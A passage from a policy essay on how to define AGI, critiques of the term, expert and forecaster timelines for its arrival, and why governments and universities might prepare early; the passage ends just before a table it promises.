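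AI's capabilities have advanced unevenly, which has spread out the points at which it meets different definitions of AGI. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at around the same time, and the differences between them would have mattered little in practice. Instead, serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expected to wait a decade or more.

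Sarma and colleagues argue that defining AGI as performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert is coherent even if AI's capabilities are uneven. The unevenness only means that AI hasn't yet passed the human level on every task.

They are right about the logic, but planners can do almost nothing with the definition until AI can do every task. Before then, AI doesn't count as AGI, even if it can do 99% of tasks. The definition would not help a finance ministry, which could lose much of its income tax revenue while AI still failed at a few tasks that hardly anyone pays for.

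Counting the tasks a system still fails doesn't show how close it is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues recognise this, saying that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it. Suppose one system fails mostly at judging distances in pictures, and another fails whenever it has to remember last week's instructions. Both might score 80%, but an accountancy firm could use the first for nearly everything, while it would have to teach the second the job again every week.

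Toner suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the development that would cause the change. People who fear that machines will improve themselves rapidly should talk about fully automated AI research, and those who fear permanent job losses should talk about AI as adaptable as people. She also lists AI that could supply its own energy and chips without human help, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Each would require different preparations, from monitoring laboratories to changing the law on how people may treat machines. These developments are still hard to measure, especially adaptability, but naming one at least lets people who disagree discuss the same thing.

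### Does talk of AGI serve the companies?

Other critics care more about who benefits from the term. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that it helps technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. They think the term's vagueness makes this possible, because a program that predicts words can pass for a solution to almost any problem. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

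Borhane Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors call this kind of postponement "generality debt" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. One co-author, Eryk Salvaggio, explains the idea for policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), where he describes leaders who put off hard decisions in the hope that a future machine will make them. He also warns of an illusion of consensus. His example is an interview between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. AGI at first meant something that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but by the end it meant systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that the second definition could describe a calculator.

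Salvaggio is also concerned with who chooses the goal. Labour unions have had little say in the pursuit of AGI, although its main purpose is to transform work. He would replace the single goal with specific ones that the people affected help to choose. Many AI researchers seem sympathetic. In a survey of 475 researchers that he cites, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But the survey covers what researchers think companies should build, and a government that agrees with them might still have to prepare for companies that pursue AGI anyway.

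In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the promise of AGI has lasted. Ordinary hype about a product ends in disappointment if the product doesn't work. He calls the promise of AGI "deep hype" because it is about transforming civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check it now, so investors can keep believing in it after particular products fail. This plausibly explains why vague promises survive, but it can't show that a given promise is false, because an accurate warning about the distant future would be just as hard to check today.

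Companies probably benefit from talking about AGI, but that doesn't make their predictions wrong, and people with nothing to sell have made similar ones. As a reader pointed out in reply to *AGI Hype*, a forum post about the industry's motives, learning that dishonest people have a reason to predict AGI shouldn't change your estimate of whether it is near. The post's author agreed that governments should examine the research for themselves instead of starting from what executives say.

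*AGI Hype* also argues that AGI distracts from present harms. If governments wrote their rules for AGI and it never came, companies would be left selling ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or the concentration of power. The post concedes that fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but predicts that competition between countries will cancel the effect.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different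 risks.

People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the distraction argument, if the argument is that worrying more about one harm makes the public worry less about others.

The experiments can't settle whether AGI distracts institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose a subject, and a research funder has to divide a budget. A headline in a survey also has much less influence than years of lobbying and news coverage. Finally, the experiments tested fear of catastrophe, but Schmidt's remark shows how hope could distract people just as much.

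As an example from government, Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on American states regulating AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so the promises were hardly decisive. The European Union put rules for present uses of AI and for the most powerful models into the same law. Nobody has shown that attention to AGI generally draws governments' attention away from present harms, but a legislature could check its own record by counting the hearings, staff and money it gives to each.

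### What the word is still good for

Despite these criticisms, simply banning the term "AGI" would be a problem, because generality is a real property that could matter a great deal, and most of the proposed replacements don't name it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" because, as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks it can't yet do, as they have many times before. A translator who loses work to software might retrain as a teacher or a legal assistant. But if the same system could learn those jobs as quickly as she could and do them for less money, retraining would no longer be a reliable answer, and a town that had budgeted for it would need to consider other options.

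That question is about generality. The term "advanced AI" doesn't raise it, because AlphaFold is advanced but will never compete for a teaching job. A threshold for hacking or biology doesn't raise it either. A nurse, a union representative or a town councillor can use "AGI" to ask it without knowing about percentiles or factor analysis. More careful language has a drawback here, and Toner quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's complaint that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over.

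Toner would still object that a shared word can hide a disagreement. One person may be thinking of a chatbot with access to tools, another of a machine that could run civilisation without us, and a third of an artificial brain with feelings. The chair of a meeting can fix this by saying at the start, "Tonight we mean AI that could learn almost any office job as well as a person," but no one does this for readers of a newspaper headline. The defence therefore works for organised public discussion, where people have time to say what they mean, but fails for laws, budgets and slogans, where others will read the word without the explanation.

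### What planners could have used instead in 2026

The alternatives to AGI would have given planners quite different information in September 2026, when Astra appeared.

| What planners followed | What they would have learned | What they would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of AGI | Some prominent people believed it had arrived, and others didn't | Which services or safeguards needed attention |
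| Developers' capability thresholds | A model about to go on sale had reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity | Effects on jobs and schools, and dangers nobody had listed |
| Transformative AI | It had not arrived | Nearly all early warning |
| Several abilities, tracked separately | AI was excellent at mathematics, much better at operating computers, and unproven on projects lasting months | How the abilities would combine in a real job |

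A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a developer describes in advance. The developer tests each new model for that ability and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it or might have it. Sarma and colleagues list frameworks of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The cybersecurity result in 2026 was specific enough to act on. A government could have asked OpenAI who would get access to Astra's hacking abilities, and warned hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses quickly.

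Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how specific a threshold can be. The lower one concerns help for people with only basic technical training, and the higher one concerns help with new or more advanced weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. Health officials could respond without a view on AGI by checking which laboratories sell made-to-order DNA and whether those laboratories screen their customers.

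The main weakness of these thresholds is that developers choose them, run most of the tests and can rewrite the rules. The thresholds also cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. They were never meant for labour ministries, which could not use them to work out whether to expect fewer jobs for accountants.

The concept of transformative AI has the opposite strengths. It directs attention to what most people ultimately care about, such as wages, growth and who holds power, and a finance ministry could use it to imagine the tax system of 2045. But it would have been almost useless as a signal in 2026. Growth and employment looked ordinary, as we would expect either if no transformation was coming or in the early years of a slow one.

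Tracking abilities separately would have been the most informative approach for most departments. Sarma and colleagues also recommend it to forecasters because AI's abilities are uneven. An education ministry could track how well AI writes and does mathematics. A labour ministry could track how long a project AI can finish without help, whether it remembers what it learned last month and what it costs per hour. The measurements are hard to interpret together. A minister could see ten of them rise and still not know when to act, and a job may depend on something nobody is measuring, such as whether clients trust the person who does it.

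Governments therefore have little reason to make AGI the event that starts a programme or releases a budget. Security agencies would do better to use thresholds, provided that someone other than the developer checks them, and labour and education ministries to track a few AI abilities that matter to their own work. Neither method would prompt anyone to ask what happens if AI learns new jobs as fast as displaced workers can. Each ministry could see AI improving at the abilities it tracks and assume that people would find work in another sector, so someone in government has to ask the question for all sectors together.

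## How likely is AGI within ten years?

Officials who ask what would happen if AI could learn most jobs will soon have to say when that might be. In the latest forecasts compared below, the year when the probability reaches 50% ranges from 2028 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions, but forecasts differ even when the question is the same.

### The forecasts as of October 2026

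AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent answers, from spring 2026, by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events).

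Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast, and its dates below come from its list of questions on 26 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a small group called the AI Futures Project, and his date comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Shane Legg's date comes from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

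| Forecast | What has to happen | When they answered | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | Every occupation can be automated | December 2024 | The same survey | 2098 |
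| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Most of the panel agrees that a product on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | April–May 2026 | AI experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same | The same | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed list of tests | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
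| Metaculus: "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder list, which includes robotics | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Legg: minimal AGI | AI can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Late 2025 | Legg | 2028 |

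The answers to the AI Impacts survey are the oldest in the table. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio says that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

An automated coder isn't AGI, since a system could write all of a company's software and still be unable to run a lawsuit. The table includes it because Kokotajlo's group treats it as the step after which progress could speed up sharply. His colleague Eli Lifland expects it in mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo does, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In an August update that moved its dates slightly earlier, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as the technology allows. If a government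 slowed development, the forecasts would be too early even if the group were right about everything else.

Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. That would put it between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

### How similar questions drew answers 69 years apart

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Participants' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

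Those dates are hard to reconcile. A dentist's job consists of tasks such as reading X-rays, drilling teeth and calming nervous patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all the tasks in a dentist's job and in every other job. Full automation should then be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecast put it 69 years later.

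Sarma and colleagues suggest in their RAND study that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This doesn't explain the survey results well, because the survey asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*, not when machines would replace all workers, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may still have pictured slow adoption.

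Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may account for part of it. One plausible reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, judges and priests, and respondents will probably think of at least one job that seems safe for a very long time. Respondents also forecast high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Anyone who answered the labour question without that assumption had to allow for wars and depressions.

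The gap also appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers' combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

Both dates have since moved earlier. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The median for full automation moved from 2116 to 2098 between the last two rounds, so the two medians are now 56 years apart. Someone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should also quote 2098, because both come from the same survey.

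Even with the same definition of AGI, a survey can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50% or for the chance of AGI by a particular year. A consistent person's answers to the two questions would match, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this general kind can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

### Turning "2050" into a chance for 2036

The Forecasting Research Institute's date is easy to misread because it depends on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens. To find the overall chance by 2050, multiply the two probabilities:

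0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.80 lowers these to about 20% and 60%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

The published figures suggest only that the chance for 2036 should be below 20%, since 2036 comes before 2039. How far below depends on the shape of the curve. Conditional chances of 15% and 22% by 2036, for example, would give overall chances of 12% and nearly 18%. The simplest way to get a more precise figure would be to ask the panel directly about 2036.

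A precise answer would also need each expert's pair of figures, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 45%.

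The panel was also forecasting when a product on sale would be recognized as AGI. A system that had the required abilities in 2036 would not count if its laboratory had not released it, or if it cost ten times as much as the people it outperformed. A security agency concerned with when a capability first appears should therefore expect it earlier than the panel's date.

### Why forecasters disagree even with the same definition

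*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who found the best expert and relied only on that person's forecast would therefore still face a wide range of dates.

Sarma and colleagues trace experts' disagreement to three questions: whether current methods can produce AGI, how quickly AI could speed up its own development, and how fast its use would spread.

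AI researchers disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 of them from 1 to 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

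AGI could require a breakthrough and still arrive soon. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. Together they make up 66% of respondents, so at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it was here or at most five years away. Some may expect the breakthrough soon, and others may not have noticed the tension. The poll had 103 respondents, so it is better evidence that researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

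Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI forecasting at Astral Codex Ten, writes in *My AI Opinions* that he thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work but is held back by confusion, invented facts and a weak grasp of its own situation. He expects those weaknesses to shrink about as fast as METR's time horizons grow. But he lists ways he could be wrong. For example, AI might need a kind of continuous learning that notes in a file can't replace, or it might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

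The second question, how much AI speeds up AI research, makes the biggest difference to the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project has a simple model that shows why. It starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates this at 2, so that engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI. The model assumes that the extra part, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals, which he puts at five months. He expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The extra part must then grow from 1 to 19:

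5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The starting uplift affects this date less than one might expect. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Using 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and using 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. Keeping an uplift of 2 but lengthening the doubling time to ten months also moves it to early 2030. The forecast depends most on the doublings continuing, and measuring today's uplift more carefully can't establish that they will.

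The group's fuller model gives similar dates when it extrapolates revenue or METR's time horizons instead of uplift. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

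Automating coding might not speed up research as much as it speeds up coding. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand AI researchers but only enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. Most of their ideas would have to wait. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, and thinks self-improvement could either stall for lack of computing power or accelerate enormously. The AI Futures Project now also takes into account that a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

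METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because people drew very different conclusions from the same measurements. Some think that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Better measurements alone may not settle disagreements about what they imply.

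The third question, how fast use spreads, affects the date only when a definition includes use. Alexander estimates capability and use separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once it can, he gives a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. A definition that required such use could move his date into the 2040s.

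Economists, superforecasters and the public largely agree that AI will have at most a moderate effect on economic growth. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that even if progress was rapid, only people from the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, describes what appears to be the same survey and says that a smaller share of people would be in the labour force under the fastest scenarios.

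In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic's economists (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of the company's staff with those of American adults. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

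Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they work for a company whose value depends on those models. Many of them may also have jobs that suit AI unusually well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time a task took by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of the public. Programmers who extrapolate from their own work may misjudge AI's progress in other jobs, such as nursing, even if they are right about programming.

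### How accurate have forecasters been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2050, but forecasters have also predicted nearer events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of those predictions, including his own as a member of the expert panel, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
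| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
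| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on economic output or employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI proposed a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

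He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a pace midway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but it doubles the score, and another doubling may take a score from 10% to 20%. Early progress on a hard test can therefore look negligible shortly before the score rises sharply.

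Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. The group estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

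Todd chose which predictions to discuss, and mathematics, programming and revenue are areas where AI has done especially well. Results in these areas are much weaker evidence about whether AI can remember last month's instructions or manage a project for half a year. The forecasters were also right about the wider economy. Their record is therefore a reason to expect measurable abilities somewhat earlier than a typical panel does, but not to expect economic effects earlier by the same amount.

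Forecasts of AGI itself have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts of the time until AGI had shortened from 50 years to five by 2025, which implied a date of roughly 2030. By July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder AGI question was October 2032. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters using roughly similar definitions. Metaculus, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, but every forecaster in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 then moved earlier.

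These reversals suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest models. FutureSearch points out that a forecaster who has already taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of her next revision, but its author admitted that he felt he could guess his. A department that rewrote its plans whenever the median moved would have done so twice in little more than a year.

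### What "within a decade" can mean to a planner

The chance of AGI by 2036 could be below 20% or well above 50%, depending on what counts as AGI. Experts' forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute imply a chance of less than 20% that there will be a product that most of the panel recognises as better than top professionals across desk work. AI Impacts' respondents, asked about the broader term "high-level machine intelligence", don't reach 50% until 2042. For full automation of labour, respondents to the 2023 survey gave only about a 10% chance by 2037.

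Alexander's dates imply a little over a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2036. Legg's forecast implies a more than 50% chance of minimal AGI, and the Metaculus forecasts imply a more than 50% chance that AI will pass the two lists of tests. These higher figures have weaker support as forecasts of AI that could replace most office workers, because Alexander is a single blogger, Legg is an executive at a company building AGI, and the Metaculus questions are about particular tests.

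A finance ministry could reasonably write that there is up to a one-in-five chance by 2036 of affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every kind of desk job, and perhaps an even chance of AI that can do most of those jobs. It should give the date and source of each estimate, and say that experts have recently underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. An education ministry more interested in whether AI can match a typical school leaver should use a higher figure. Either ministry could describe its estimate as "a substantial chance of AGI within a decade" if it said which kind of AGI it meant.

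## Why discuss the consequences before AGI arrives?

Shane Legg urged the heads of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities, to have every faculty study what AGI would mean for it. He explained in his interview with Google DeepMind that law, medicine, engineering and economics all deal with activities that depend on human intelligence, so each faculty would have to think again if machines could supply intelligence cheaply. His company can't do that thinking for them, because people who build AI rarely know how a court or a hospital works.

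The interviewer, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked Legg whether he felt like the experts who were warning about a pandemic in March 2020 while people still went to pubs and football matches. He said he did, a bit, but he found the disbelief understandable. Most predictions that something enormous is about to happen don't come true, so ignoring them is usually sensible. He would make an exception when something fundamental is driving the change.

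AGI is harder to see coming than the pandemic was. In March 2020 epidemiologists could count infections doubling every few days, and people in London could look at hospitals in northern Italy to see what was coming. No country has yet experienced the arrival of AGI. The closest equivalent to a case count is the growth of computing power and investment, which Sarma and colleagues rate among the most robust signals in their RAND study. They add that computing power alone isn't enough to produce AGI and that investors can be wrong.

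Legg's appeal depends on five premises:

- AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within a decade.
- It would affect most institutions.
- Good responses take years to put in place.
- Some early choices are hard to reverse.
- Too few people outside AI are working on the consequences.

Current forecasts support a substantial chance of AGI within a decade, from at most one in five to about even, depending on what AGI means. That chance alone doesn't justify discussing the consequences early, because if good responses took only a month, governments could wait for AGI to arrive even if they were certain it was coming.

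### Who would be affected, and who is working on it

Legg's rule of thumb is that advanced AI could do, at least in part, any job that someone could do over the internet with an ordinary laptop. By this rule, AGI would affect law firms, tax offices, universities, insurers and newspapers. It would also affect a plumbing company's office staff, but not its plumbers for some time, because robots would have to become good enough at plumbing and then cheaper than a person.

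How much it would affect them is less certain. Legg imagines a software team that needs 20 engineers where it used to need 100, but economists disagree about the effect across the whole economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, reports that some expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. So far there is no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers has weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Adoption is also uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

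An institution can have a lot to decide even if nobody there loses a job. A court, for example, has to judge whether a recording is genuine. So most institutions in countries where people use AI heavily would probably have to reconsider something, but saying that AGI would transform most of them is a much bigger claim.

Legg's view that too few people outside AI are working on this comes from his conversations. Specialists in other fields often tell him that AI is an interesting or amusing tool, and describe something it failed to do when they tried it a year ago. He finds many members of the public quicker to take it seriously. They ask him how a machine that speaks more languages than they do and explains their tax return isn't already intelligent. He suspects that experts like to believe their subject is too deep for AI.

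A kinder explanation for a tax lawyer's scepticism about AI is that she notices when a fluent answer would cost her client a lot of money, and most other people don't. If so, her scepticism is partly good evidence about the AI she tried, but it is a poor reason not to think about what her profession would do with a much better one.

Legg gives no count of the people working on these questions, so his claim is only an impression. The safety report offers some support for it, because it was a large expert effort and still omits most of the topics on his list. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems, and its chapters on effects across society deal with labour markets and human autonomy. Any university could check the claim against its own staff by counting how many of its lawyers, doctors and economists have a funded project on the subject.

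### How long preparation takes

The European Union's AI Act illustrates lead time, the time between deciding on a policy and having it work. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help choose job applicants, assess people's credit or operate medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives most of the dates.

| Date | What happened, or will happen |
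|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act |
| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline and then an extended one |
| August 2026 | High-risk duties were originally due to begin |
| October 2026 | The first of the standards appears |
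| December 2027 | Duties begin for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The first high-risk duties therefore apply a little over six and a half years after the proposal, and the last more than seven years after it. A law proposed in October 2026 that took equally long would begin to apply between spring 2033 and early 2034.

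Negotiating the text took only about half of the time. Companies then had two years to prepare, and shortly before the deadline the EU gave them another 16 months to two years. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) attributes the extension to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because the law presumes that a company following them has complied. Without them, a company that makes hiring software has to guess what "accurate enough" means. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), six days before the duties would have begun. The wait may be even longer for software that private employers already use, because the rules cover a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly.

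Legislators worked faster on another part of the same Act. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one, and its duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years ahead of the high-risk duties in the original proposal. Legislators could move quickly because they already had a bill to amend and relied on a code of practice instead of waiting for standards.

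Not every measure takes as long as a law that 27 countries had to agree on. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, but it could not have trained thousands of intensive-care nurses in that time. Some preparations for AGI would also be quick and others slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that even if governments wait for actual job losses before spending heavily, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work to set up.

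### Choices that are hard to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

His example was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. It could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk. Later generations could see that problem, but by then the houses, shops and roads were already built.

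Collingridge distrusted long-range forecasts of social effects. He advised choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, rather than trying harder to predict. This supports discussing AGI early without committing to a rigid plan.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's account, the evidence comes late, but the technology has stabilised by then. AI may not stabilise, and companies have usually replaced a generation of models by the time researchers have measured its effects on programmers or pupils.

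Releasing an open-weight model is the clearest case of a choice that nobody can reverse. The developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone can download and run them. Bengio and colleagues say these models have real benefits, especially for researchers and companies with less money. However, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and developers can't recall them after finding a dangerous flaw. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can quickly switch the model off.

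Many other choices are much easier to undo. A university that abolishes written exams can bring them back the following year, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems less than a week before they were due to apply. But rules can become entrenched once companies have paid to comply with them and officials have built careers on enforcing them. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be careful with early regulation as well as early releases.

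### When is it worth starting now?

A simple rule is to prepare if the probability of AGI, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid, exceeds the cost:

probability × loss avoided > cost

Suppose a labour ministry could spend $100 million on a system to support and retrain large numbers of office workers, and the system would avoid $1 billion in losses if it were ready when AGI arrived. If the probability of AGI arriving is 20%, the expected saving is $200 million, so the ministry should build the system. At 5% the expected saving is only $50 million, which is less than the cost, and the two are equal at 10%.

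From this, the ministry can judge whether the system is worth having, but not whether to start building it now. The ministry could wait for a clear sign that AGI was close. If the sign came two years before AGI and the system took one year to build, the ministry could wait and still finish in time. If the system took four years, it would be two years late. Even starting now might be too late, because a four-year project would be unfinished if AGI arrived in the third year.

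The table shows how much the ministry would gain by starting now instead of waiting for the sign. It assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, that the sign comes two years before it, and that an unfinished system avoids no losses.

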